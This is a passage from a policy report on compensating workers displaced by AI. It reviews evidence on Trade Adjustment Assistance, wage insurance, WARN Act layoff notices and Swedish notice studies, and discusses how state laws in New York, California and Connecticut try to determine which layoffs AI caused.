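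The studies also measured different groups, which widens the gap between their results. D'Amico and Schochet estimated the effect on people who received substantial help, while Hyman estimated the average effect of approval on everyone a petition covered, including people who never used the programme. The gain per participant should therefore be larger than Hyman's average.

Hyman's method is better suited to finding out whether TAA raised workers' earnings, and the results give good reason to doubt that the programme made them poorer. The size of the gain is less certain. Hyman's estimate of $50,000 is nearly twice the $26,880 a year that these workers earned on average before their layoffs, whereas Davis and von Wachter put the entire 20-year loss from a layoff in good times at 1.4 years' pay. Hyman's workers may have had more to recover, though, because they often lived in places with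 few other jobs.

Hyman's results also apply most directly to borderline petitions, because an investigator's leniency made no difference when every investigator would have reached the same decision. Hyman needed an employer's name and address to match its petition to Census records, so the sample consists largely of stand-alone manufacturing plants, whose workers had little in common with support agents at an insurance company.

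Hyman's estimate of the return to society is also modest, at 0% to 9.1% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund TAA are assumed to harm the economy. Workers earned a return of nearly 50% a year on the wages they gave up, because the government paid all the other costs. The programme could therefore be a much better deal for participants than for taxpayers.

### Wage insurance for workers over 50

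*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a study of the government's general retraining programme, found that the rate of successful retraining fell from 0.75 among 15- to 19-year-olds to 0.50 by age 60, and that older trainees were less likely to raise their wages. Wage insurance pays people to go back to work rather than to study.

Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups were much alike, but only the older workers could claim the insurance at once, so a sudden change in employment or earnings at age 50 would suggest that the subsidy mattered. The data cover 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. The workers' petitions dated from May 2009 or later, and all of them had lost their jobs by the end of 2013.

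Disability insurance rules also become more generous at 50, which leads some people to leave work. To separate this effect from that of wage insurance, Hyman and colleagues measured the change at 50 among workers whose petitions the Department had refused, who could claim disability benefits but not wage insurance. They then subtracted it from the change among approved workers.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the two years after the layoff. The effect on employment disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Over those four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than the $68,630 that slightly younger workers earned, an increase of 27%, not counting the subsidy.

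Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about three months less out of work after the layoff, and those who found a job were paid about as much as the younger workers. This somewhat eases the concern that the subsidy encourages people to settle for lower wages. Hyman and colleagues suggest that the subsidy did make people willing to take lower offers, but that returning to work sooner offset this, because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

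NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, shows that at age 50 the cumulative earnings of refused workers dropped by about $14,000 over four years. Only about $4,000 of the estimated $18,260 gain is therefore an increase in approved workers' earnings. The rest is a drop that wage insurance seems to have prevented. Evidence from age 55 supports this interpretation. Disability rules loosen again at that age while eligibility for wage insurance does not change, and approved workers' employment and earnings fell by about as much as those of refused workers had at 50.

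Wage insurance also appears to have paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker from lower unemployment insurance payments and higher tax revenue. The subsidy cost about $2,970 per worker and administration another $149, leaving a net gain of about $7,700. They still found a net gain when they used only the results for approved workers.

Slightly more than half of the saving came from UI, and that part was unusually large because of TAA's extended payments. A scheme for workers with only 26 weeks of UI would save less. The extra tax revenue would still cover the costs if the full $18,260 gain is right, but not if the gain is closer to $4,000. In a large programme, subsidised workers might also take jobs that other people would have got. Fewer than 0.3% of new UI claimants were eligible for wage insurance under TAA, too few to show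 whether this would happen.

Trials in other countries were less encouraging. In Canada's Earnings Supplement Project, a random sample of displaced workers in five cities could receive 75% of the gap between their old and new wages for two years. The effects were modest, and few people claimed. Germany offered displaced workers over 50 half of the gap in the first year and 30% in the second. When researchers told eligible workers about the scheme, awareness rose but claims barely increased, and the estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to be useful.

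Strict rules may explain some of these disappointing results. The Canadian scheme required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the German one required them to apply before starting the new job. TAA's own wage insurance pilot also had a 26-week deadline, and few workers claimed until Congress replaced the pilot with a permanent version in 2009. Hyman and colleagues found that, under the permanent version, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. The comparison across countries is weak evidence about deadlines, because the trials also differed in their subsidies, labour markets and methods.

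Mathematica and its partner had also tried to evaluate the American pilot. But Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) reported "serious doubts" about their comparison group for wage insurance in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, so the later study is the first reliable American estimate.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. Those aged 50 to 54, who were eligible for wage insurance, returned to work sooner than those aged 45 to 49. After about three years, however, the older group's earnings relative to their old jobs were the same as the younger group's or slightly lower. The study also found no effect on whether people changed industry, moved to another county or joined a different kind of firm, so it does not show that wage insurance leads to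 better careers. Most of the younger group had taken TAA training, so wage insurance may have achieved roughly what training did, only faster. Older workers also tend to earn less after a layoff whatever help they receive, which would make wage insurance look less effective than it was.

For a support agent in her fifties, wage insurance looks like the most promising part of TAA. There is much less evidence about a 30-year-old agent, who has more years left to benefit from training and might respond differently to a subsidy.

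### How many workers TAA reached

Leibenluft argues that TAA helped the workers who used it but failed as compensation because most of those harmed by trade never did. From 2004 to 2006, approved petitions covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. At 130,000 workers a year, TAA would have needed about 15 years to cover 2 million people, and it also served workers who had lost jobs to imports from other countries. The comparison is rough, since 2 million is an upper estimate and some of those workers soon found jobs without help.

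Workers dropped out at each step. They could get help only after someone filed a petition, so their chances depended on an employer, union or colleague who knew about TAA and suspected that trade had caused the job losses. The Department of Labor also refused many petitions. In the 2012 evaluation, of every 100 workers covered by an approved petition, only about 50 received substantial help and about 25 received TAA-funded training. Fewer than 10 could have ended up in the occupation they trained for. Some of the 50 who received little or no help had probably found work quickly, but others never learned what they could claim. In one survey, only 53% of workers eligible for TAA knew about its wage insurance.

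To reach more people, some states ran telephone hotlines, searched unemployment insurance records for layoffs that officials had missed, and paid former co-workers to contact colleagues. In some states, unions helped persuade reluctant workers to come forward, and unions filed about 13% of all petitions between 1974 and 2016. The jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized, so an AI programme that relied on petitions would have less help from unions.

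TAA spent little in total because it reached few people. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. At that rate, helping 1 million workers displaced by AI would cost about $21 billion. A program that reached most of the people it was meant to help would need a far larger budget than TAA ever had, even at the same spending per person.

Policymakers would also have to decide whether an AI compensation programme should help people who were never hired. TAA required a layoff or a cut in hours or wages, so a programme modelled on it could help the insurer's 100 dismissed agents but not the people who might have filled the 50 empty posts. If AI mainly reduces hiring, such a programme would miss much of the harm even if every eligible worker claimed.

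Help also often came late. In the 2012 evaluation, participation peaked in the third quarter after the UI claim, and Leibenluft reports that workers often waited months or years after their layoff for their first TAA services. People who entered training sooner did better, although those with better prospects may simply have enrolled faster. Congress tried to shorten the wait in 2002 by giving the Department of Labor 40 days to decide on a petition. But the 40 days began only when someone filed, and by then many workers had been without a wage for weeks. If employers had to announce layoffs in advance, officials could start reviewing petitions while workers were still being paid.

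## What advance notice of layoffs does for workers

Advance notice is one of the lightest duties a law can place on a deploying firm. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires it, took effect in February 1989. The requirement applies whatever the reason for the layoff, so workers do not have to show that AI caused it.

### What the WARN Act requires

The Act covers private employers with at least 100 full-time employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a 2013 primer, such an employer must give 60 days' written notice if it does any of the following at a single site:

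- closes the site, or a unit within it, so that at least 50 people lose their jobs
- lays off 50 to 499 people who make up at least 33% of the workforce there
- lays off 500 or more people

The notice goes to the workers or their union, the state office that helps displaced workers, and the head of the local government. Part-time staff and people hired in the past six months do not count towards the thresholds, though they should receive notice if other job losses trigger it.

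Employers can give shorter notice after a natural disaster, or when they could not reasonably have foreseen the cause of the layoff, such as a major customer suddenly cancelling a contract. A struggling company trying to save a site can also delay notice of its closure if the news would scare off the investors or customers it needs. Replacing support agents with software usually takes months of planning, so the insurer would have trouble using any of these exceptions.

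An employer that breaks the law owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, less a day for every day of notice it gave. It may also owe a fine of $500 a day, which it can avoid by paying the workers in full within three weeks. Courts have disagreed about whether back pay covers every calendar day in the 60-day period or only the working days, though most of the appeals courts that had ruled by 2003 counted only working days. An agent on $45,000 a year would get about $10,400 if a court counted calendar days and about $7,300 if it counted working days.

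No agency enforces the Act. The Department of Labor writes the regulations but cannot investigate or penalise employers, so workers, unions or local governments have to sue in federal court, which cannot stop the layoff. Where courts count only working days when calculating back pay, an employer that gives no notice owes its workers roughly the wages and benefits it would have paid during the notice period.

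### A layoff outside the law

The insurer in the running example would not have to warn anyone. If all 400 agents work at one site, dismissing 100 of them at once cuts 25% of the workforce, which is below the 33% threshold. The insurer would have to give notice only if it dismissed at least 132 agents, or more if other staff worked at the same site.

Whether an employer owes notice also depends on the timing and location of the layoffs. The law adds together layoffs at the same site within 90 days, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. If the insurer dismissed 70 agents in January and 70 in February, it would owe notice to all 140, but if it delayed the second round until June, it would owe notice to nobody. An insurer with 100 agents in each of four offices could dismiss 25 at every office without notice, because the law counts each site separately. The 50 posts that the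 insurer left empty don't count, because nobody lost a job.

Some states have stricter laws. Iowa's covers employers with at least 25 employees, and California's and Illinois's cover those with at least 75, according to the law firm Troutman's guide *Avoiding Costly WARN Act Missteps in an Era of Economic Uncertainty* (2026). California, Iowa and Vermont have also dropped the one-third rule (Malik and Rabier, *A Word of WARN-ing*, 2025), so the insurer would have to warn its 100 agents if they worked in California. New York requires 90 days' notice. Li's *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees* (2026) reports that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges filed a notice on 6 November for almost 900 layoffs in New York by 4 February 2027, exactly 90 days later.

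A bill in Congress, the Fair Warning Act (H.R. 5761), would extend the federal notice period to 90 days. It would also require notice when as few as 10 people at a site lose their jobs in a layoff, or five in a closure, according to Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026). Violators would owe an extra 30 days' pay on top of back pay, so breaking the law would cost more than obeying it. The bill had no Republican cosponsors in December 2025.

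### Coverage and compliance

The most detailed count of how often the Act applies is more than 20 years old. For *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected the notices that employers had sent to every state in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then compared them with its records of sites where at least 50 people had claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks.

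| 2001 | Mass layoffs | Closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Events the Act appeared to cover | 948 (13%) | 1,026 (82%) | 1,974 (24%) |
| Share of covered events with a notice | 26% | 46% | 36% |

The one-third rule alone excluded 45% of the mass layoffs, which affected about 415,000 workers. Employers gave notice in 717 of the covered events, or about 9% of all events counted. About two-thirds of the notices arrived at least 60 days before the layoff, and 7% arrived after it.

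These figures probably overstate lawbreaking. Some employers paid workers instead of warning them, or offered severance to workers who signed away their right to notice, and GAO had to infer from imperfect data which events the Act covered. Employers also sent 5,349 notices, far more than the law seemed to require, apparently because many warned workers when they were unsure whether they had to. But lawyers told GAO that other employers arranged their layoffs to stay below the thresholds.

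Newer evidence is patchy because the federal government does not collect the notices. In Alabama, most employers that have filed notices since 1998 gave less than 60 days' warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (2025). Workers filed more than 200 federal lawsuits citing the WARN Act in the year to December 2025. Those suits show that some workers enforce the law, but not how many employers escape enforcement.

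Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Census Bureau have assembled about 80,000 advance layoff notices from 33 states. Their slides, *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024), report that the notices cover about 1.5% of all private-sector layoffs and discharges. Those layoffs and discharges include firings for misconduct and dismissals from small firms, so the notices cover a larger share of mass layoffs.

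Some workers also receive notice of a layoff that turns out smaller than announced. Fallick, Foote and colleagues compared the number of jobs each notice put at risk with the largest fall in employment at that site over the next six months, and found that at many sites employment fell by less than the notice had announced. State officials who use the notices to plan help for displaced workers will therefore sometimes prepare for more workers than need it.

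### Whether the law led employers to give more notice

Economists long believed that the WARN Act had made little difference, mainly because a 1994 study by John Addison and McKinley Blackburn found that displaced workers were no more likely to report long written notice in the first three years after the Act took effect. In *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024) repeated the analysis using the same national survey through 2022, with about 45,000 displaced workers.

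The share of laid-off workers who had at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–1991 to about 20% in 1992–1993 and stayed near that level. The rise happened in every region at about the same time, which fits a federal law better than a local cause. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski suggest that employers needed time to learn about the WARN Act and to see that workers would sue. Lawsuits were rare until 1991, when they began to increase. Because the Act applied everywhere at once, there is no comparison group of American workers to show what would have happened without it, and another national change in the early 1990s could account for part of the rise.

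The 20% is much higher than the 1.5% in the Census work because the survey covers a narrower group of job losers and counts notices that employers gave voluntarily. Even so, about four in five displaced workers get less than a month's written warning.

State notice laws had mixed effects. When New York raised required notice from 60 to 90 days in 2009, the median notice there rose by about a month. But in three large states that passed their own notice laws, Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski found no clear rise in the share of workers who received long notice. The survey has few displaced workers in any one state, so they could easily have missed a small increase.

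### What notice did for American workers

Malik and Rabier looked for that increase by combining seven states that adopted notice laws between 2003 and 2019 and comparing them with states that had none. In their sample of 17,086 displaced workers, the laws raised the chance of receiving more than 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points overall, and by nearly 7 points in states whose laws covered smaller firms.

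Workers with long notice did better on almost every measure. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to have a period without work, and they earned about 8% more when surveyed one to three years after the layoff. But employers choose whom to warn. In the seven states, workers who received notice had been in their jobs for 6.8 years on average and had earned $1,026 a week, compared with 5.5 years and $886 for all displaced workers there. Workers with notice might have found new jobs sooner than others even without it.

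To remove this bias, Malik and Rabier studied extra notice that came from new state laws and had nothing to do with the worker. Their standard estimate implied that long notice cut the chance of joblessness by more than 70 percentage points, which is not believable. Such estimates become unreliable when a law changes the behaviour of only a few employers. They then used a method that gives more weight to workers who received notice because of the laws, and found that notice reduced the chance of any joblessness by 5.3 points. For joblessness lasting more than a week among workers with no education beyond high school, the estimated reduction was 9.2 points, though this estimate is imprecise. They found no reliable effect on earnings or on how long people were out of work.

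A reduction of about 5 points in the share of displaced workers who become jobless is plausible, but the estimate depends on the small increase in notice that the state laws produced. The reduction is also modest, since 85% of workers with long notice had a spell without work, compared with 89% of the others. If a state law gives notice to 4 more displaced workers in every 100, and notice keeps about 5% of those workers from becoming jobless, the law spares about 2 displaced workers in every 1,000. This helps explain why earlier studies found so little effect.

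Fallick, Foote and colleagues planned a stronger test, which would compare workers at firms just above and just below the Act's thresholds and follow them through Census earnings records. As of January 2024, they had matched the notices to the records but had no results for workers.

### The Swedish evidence

The best evidence that notice itself helps workers comes from Sweden. Many Swedish collective agreements give white-collar workers with ten years' service an extra six months' notice if they are over 55. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses official records of layoffs from 2005 to 2016 to compare workers on either side of that age, much as the American wage insurance study did at age 50.

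Workers just over 55 received 2.6 months more notice than workers just under 55, who received 6.7 months. The older workers stayed at their old firm 1.3 months longer and spent almost 1.3 months less without work over the next two years. They did not take longer to start a new job. Displacement cut wages in the next job by 9.3% for the younger workers and 6.1% for the older ones. The older workers earned 11% more in the calendar year after the notice, but the difference had disappeared after two years.

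Their employers also paid them about half a month's wages more in severance, which could have produced some of these gains. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the effects of notice and severance by using the fact that Swedish unions bargain for everyone at once, so workers under 55 tend to get more severance when many of the colleagues who leave with them are over 55. An extra month of notice reduced time without work by 0.6 months and raised the next wage by 1.7%. Extra severance worth about a month's pay lengthened time without work by 1.5 months and did not raise wages.

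The likely explanation is that people search for jobs more effectively while they still have one. In three comparisons, Cederlöf and colleagues found that the same amount of searching was 12% to 29% more likely to produce a job if the person was employed. A worker who still has a salary can also afford to wait for a better offer.

The Swedish gains are larger and clearer than the American ones partly because the rules are stronger. Swedish firms must send the public employment service a list of the workers they are dismissing at least two months before the first departure, and unions negotiate over the list. The age limit also creates a clean comparison, whereas employers' choices complicate the comparison in the American studies. But the Swedish study measures the effect of lengthening a notice period that was already more than six months for well-paid workers in their fifties, whose position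 differs from that of a support agent with two years' service and no notice. Malik and Rabier's finding that less educated workers gained most suggests that notice could help such an agent, at least in moving to the next job without a gap.

### What notice costs the employer

Writing and sending the notice costs employers little, less than $1,300 on average by their own estimates in the GAO report, excluding lawsuits. Employers worried more that staff would leave early or damage the business, but of 23 who had given notice, 17 had seen some people resign and only two called this a hardship. Two had experienced sabotage. These employers had chosen to give notice, so those who gave none may have had better reasons to worry.

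The larger cost is lost work. Cederlöf and colleagues compared firms that had layoffs of similar size but had to give different amounts of notice, and estimated that a worker's productivity fell by about a third after the notice. Firms also kept some workers longer than they needed them. For each worker who qualified for the longer Swedish period, they weighed these costs against the gains, measured in months of the worker's pay:

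- Earlier re-employment and better wages added 1.16 months.
- Lower productivity during the notice period cost 0.49 months.
- Keeping workers longer than necessary cost 0.38 months.

The net gain was 0.29 months, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be zero or a small loss. The calculation also leaves out any effect on hiring, which could fall if employers expect new workers to be more expensive to dismiss.

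If the insurer's AI service were ready and a law required it to keep each agent for another 60 days, it would pay about $7,400 in wages per agent. If it gave notice two months before switching on the service, it would avoid most of this expense and lose only some of the agents' effort. A notice law therefore costs least when the employer knows about the change well in advance, as it usually does with AI. In Sweden, firms that would lose most from keeping a worker on notice can also agree to pay severance instead, and many American employers do something similar.

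### What notice can and cannot replace

When employers pay workers instead of giving them notice, the workers get money but lose the time to look for a new job while still employed. State officials also lose the chance to visit the workplace before the layoff to explain training and benefits, and workers who have already left are difficult to find.

Notice can replace some unemployment insurance. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that longer notice saved the Swedish government about a quarter of a month's pay per worker in benefits. An American law would save less if its notice period were shorter, but it would still move part of the cost of a layoff from the public to the employer.

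Advance notice cannot replace much of a worker's lost income. Two months' pay is about 12% of the $63,000 that an agent could lose over a career, based on the estimate for layoffs in good times. The Swedish earnings gains lasted only about two years. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act does not pay for retraining.

Layoff notices give states a dated record of which employers are cutting jobs and how many. New York now requires employers to disclose in these notices whether AI or automation led to the layoff, and California passed a similar requirement in September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the amendment leaves the thresholds for notice unchanged, so employers making smaller cuts still won't have to disclose anything.

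## Deciding which job losses AI caused

A duty to compensate workers displaced by AI applies only if someone can show that AI was the reason they lost their jobs. An employer that owes severance only for AI layoffs needs to know why a job ended before it pays, and so does a fund that helps only workers displaced by AI. The government can collect a tax on tokens or payroll without knowing this, but it would need to know if Congress limited the benefits to people whose work AI took over.

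Deciding which job losses AI caused means estimating how many would have happened without it. Suppose an insurer dismissed 100 agents in the year it introduced AI to handle customer calls, but it also lost customers that year and would have dismissed 30 agents anyway. AI then caused 70 dismissals, but nobody can say which 70. Managers probably chose who left by seniority or performance, not by which calls the software took over. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US program for workers displaced by trade, avoided this problem by approving or refusing everyone at a site together. Officials still had to decide how large a part imports must have played, and their answers varied widely.

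### The trade petition record

Under the 1962 law that created TAA, workers had to show that trade agreements had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. In about the first six years, workers filed 26 petitions and the Tariff Commission approved none. Leibenluft blames wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, an even stricter reading by the commission, and neglect by the White House. The commission approved its first petitions in November 1969 and applied the same law more generously after that.

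In 1974 Congress loosened the test, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to a layoff, and gave officials 60 days to decide. They approved help for 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. The approval rate was 65% in the late 1970s and 81% in 1980. The Reagan administration, which wanted to end the programme, began judging claims more strictly in 1981, and the rate was below 15% in 1981 and 1982.

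A drop of more than 65 percentage points in a year is hard to explain without a change in how officials judged the cases. Politics may not account for the whole fall, since the 1981 petitions may have been weaker than those of 1980. Hyman's strict and lenient investigators showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Words such as "importantly" leave much of the decision to the person applying them.

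Hyman's estimate implies that a refusal cost workers in borderline cases about $50,000 in earnings over ten years. The administration's discretion over claims also gave it control over spending, because a programme that approves 81% of claims helps more than five times as many people as one that approves 15% of the same claims. The refusals discouraged applications too. One expert whom Leibenluft quotes suspected a "widespread misapprehension that the program was abolished".

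Even a prompt decision, made in 60 days, takes up a third of the 26 weeks for which most states pay unemployment insurance (UI), when workers most need help. AI cases would probably take longer than trade cases. A trade investigator could look up import figures for a product and ask customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Customs records don't show when a workplace adopts AI, and the employer holds most of the evidence, including its contract with the vendor, the share of calls the software answers and the plan that justified buying it.

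### New York's automation question

A state can ask employers whether automation caused their layoffs, as New York has done since March 2025. A company that files notice of a mass layoff there must give its reasons on a form, and if it ticks "technological innovation or automation", it must name the technology. The magazine WIRED examined the results in February 2026, and Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* summarises its findings. In more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, none of the 162 employers had ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

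National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that the count was still zero in mid-May. Giella (2026) repeated the figure on 3 December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, but she may be relying on the spring count, because she refers to "the year since" the change.

One explanation is that AI causes few mass layoffs in New York. Employers gave ordinary reasons in their notices, such as a weak economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy or relocation. The other is that employers know AI played a part and don't report it. Nationally, employers attributed just under 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. At that rate, employers would have attributed about 1,400 of the 28,300 job losses in New York's notices to automation. The comparison is loose because a few large technology companies can dominate the national figure, but it makes it unlikely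 that AI caused none of New York's losses.

Estimates of the share of job losses caused by AI depend heavily on who gives the reason for the losses. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports two of the figures below, one from the layoff tracker SkillSyncer and one from the polling company Gallup.

| Who gave the reason | What was counted | Share attributed to AI |
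|---|---|---|
| Companies, according to SkillSyncer | 267 layoffs recorded by 1 July 2026 | 56% cited AI or automation as a contributing cause |
| Employers, in announcements tallied by Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Job cuts from January to November 2026 | 21% |
| Laid-off workers, in a Gallup poll | Workers' main reason for their layoff, published June 2026 | 1% |
| Employers, on New York's form | More than 750 notices since March 2025 | 0% |

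The figures cover different periods and units, but those differences are too small to explain a range from 0% to 56%. Employers' own figures differ most when they are reporting to different audiences. Citing AI as the reason for layoffs may impress investors, but naming it on a government form brings publicity and possibly legal trouble. Workers may not know what their managers were planning. Gallup also noted that AI can make a wider restructuring possible without anyone calling it an AI layoff.

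The design of the question makes the zero harder to interpret. New York added it to the form without amending the law, so employers may think that answering is optional. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Some layoffs never reach the form. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports a union's claim that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx dismissed 12 nurses because of an AI system. That layoff was too small to require a notice, so the hospital did not have to give the state a reason.

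### Broader reporting duties

New York's legislature passed a broader measure in June 2026. The AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies, and any business in the state with more than 50 employees, to report each year how AI had affected their staff. They would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, how working hours had changed, and how many posts they had left unfilled. Companies that failed to report could face penalties of up to $500 a day. In late August, the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) announced that the sponsors were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill. She has until the end of the year to decide.

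Opponents of reporting requirements doubt that employers can tell whether AI caused a job loss. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that Senator George Borrello asked during the debate how anyone would know that AI was the cause. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools help people work faster, and clear cases such as chatbots replacing support agents are the exception. If a tool lets 10 people do the work of 12, and the employer later dismisses two of them in a downturn, its managers may honestly disagree about why those jobs were lost. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, suggested getting information from AI developers instead. Developers could supply it faster and know which tasks people use their models for, but they cannot see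 their customers' payrolls.

Connecticut has a narrower rule. Since 1 October 2026, an employer filing a federal layoff notice must tell the state whether the layoffs are "related to" its use of AI or another technological change, according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). "Related to" should be an easier test to meet than "caused by".

According to Giella, a bill in Congress called the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Employers in every state would at least answer the same question, but the bill would still rely on their own judgment of the cause, as New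 York's form does.

### California's SB 951

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 951 on 30 September 2026. Early versions of the bill would have given workers displaced by AI new rights (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026), but the final law mainly gives the state more information about those workers (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026).

| | Early version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an AI layoff | 90 days | 60 days, as for any other mass layoff |
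| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less | 50 employees within 30 days, at a site that has employed at least 75 |
| Other jobs with the employer | Right to bid first, if the employer had more than 100 workers | No such right |
| Protection during the notice period | No discharge without good cause | No new protection |
| Decision to stop hiring because of AI | Employer must report it | State must study AI's effect on hiring by 1 January 2028 |

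When AI or other automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must add to its notice how many jobs it is cutting for this reason, in which occupations and where, which tasks the technology will take over, and what type of technology it is. It must also write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The state will publish summaries of these notices and a total each quarter. The law sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Giella gives July 2027.

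The bill's cause test changed twice. It first covered decisions to stop hiring that were "directly and primarily" due to AI, and then only those that AI caused "in whole". Business groups objected to the second wording. *SB 951* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which argued that sole causation was almost impossible to establish and cited New York's zero as evidence. The committee agreed that hardly any layoff has a single cause and broadened the test by adding "or in substantial part". But the law does not define "substantial", and the employer is the first to judge whether a decision meets the test.

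If the insurer's 100 agents worked at one site in California, they would get the same 60 days' notice as before, and the notice would say that AI had replaced them. Under the early version they would have had another 30 days, worth about $3,700 each in wages, and the first chance at any vacancy in the claims department. The insurer would also have had to tell the state when it stopped hiring agents. Public employers had objected that giving displaced workers the first chance at vacancies conflicted with civil service rules, which require competition for jobs.

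A summer version of the bill also required employers to name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI system. The final law requires only the type of system, so a state that wanted to charge developers according to the jobs their models replaced could not get the names from these notices. Legislators also removed a clause that would have let the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage laws, enforce the notice rules. Littler notes that the penalties are unchanged. The $500 daily fine applies to employers that fail to notify officials, and it is unclear what an employer would owe if it sent a notice on time but left out AI.

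### Cases that defeat a cause test

Even an honest employer and a careful official would struggle to decide who should be compensated for jobs that were never filled. The insurer could count its 50 empty posts, and New York's bill would require it to, but nobody can identify the people it would have hired. Unions supporting SB 951 told the Assembly committee that the software company Salesforce had laid off 4,000 support staff and stopped hiring lawyers and software engineers because of AI. The support staff could apply for compensation, but an engineer could not prove that Salesforce would otherwise have hired them. A government could still use counts of unfilled posts to help set the size of a tax or a training budget.

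Outsourcing creates a different gap. Suppose the insurer closes its call centre and hires an outside company whose software answers most of the calls. The insurer uses no AI itself, so it could tell Connecticut that the layoffs were unrelated to its use of AI. It is less clear whether the insurer could say the same under California's wording, because the AI system that replaces the jobs need not belong to the employer. TAA had similar gaps, and Congress spent decades closing them. It added workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada in the 1990s, then in 2002 workers who made parts for goods that competed with imports, and finally service workers.

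A firm's use of AI can also cause layoffs at its competitors. If an insurer uses AI to cut its premiums and takes customers from a rival that never bought AI, the rival may dismiss 60 agents. AI caused those losses, just as imports can cause layoffs at a factory, even though the insurer that used it may have dismissed nobody. A rule that charged the agents' former employer would charge the company that AI had harmed. To attribute the losses to AI, an official would have to show that it enabled the insurer to cut its premiums and that customers left because of the price.

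Companies also cut staff to pay for AI. The committee's analysis cites press reports that the software company Oracle laid off workers to fund its AI data centres. Oracle's annual filing shows that its workforce fell by about 21,000 in the year to mid-2026, and separately states that using AI had led to job reductions. Workers laid off to fund data centres probably would not meet California's test, although workers whose tasks AI took over as part of the same strategy would.

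Some employers exaggerate AI's role. The committee cites a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the website Resume.org, in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The figure is rough, since Resume.org is a commercial site and asked a leading question, but an official still cannot take an employer's public statement as proof that AI caused a job loss.

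### Incentives to admit or deny

The rule on who pays influences what employers report as the cause of layoffs. The Automation Displacement Protection Act, a bill introduced in New York in 2026, would require an employer that replaced workers with AI to keep them on for 90 days, pay them for that time or retrain them. For an agent earning $45,000, 90 days' pay is about $11,100, so admitting that AI replaced the 100 agents would cost the insurer about $1.1 million. If it called the layoffs a restructuring, it would owe nothing, because a cut of a quarter of the staff is too small to trigger New York's ordinary notice rule.

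A penalty can offset this temptation, but it must be large. Let C be the charge for each worker, p the chance that officials detect a false denial, and F the fine for each worker when they do. Admitting costs C, while denying costs p(C + F) on average. Admitting is cheaper only if

F > C(1 − p)/p.

If officials detect one false denial in ten, the fine must exceed nine times the charge to deter lying, or about $100,000 per agent and $10 million for the whole layoff. The bill's top penalty of $10,000 a day would take about 1,000 days to reach that sum. Violators could also lose state grants and tax incentives for five years, which would matter more to some firms. Many managers would answer honestly without any penalty, and some would fear a lawsuit or a whistleblower, so fewer would lie than the formula implies. But New York employers have reported no AI layoffs, even though reporting one costs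 them nothing directly.

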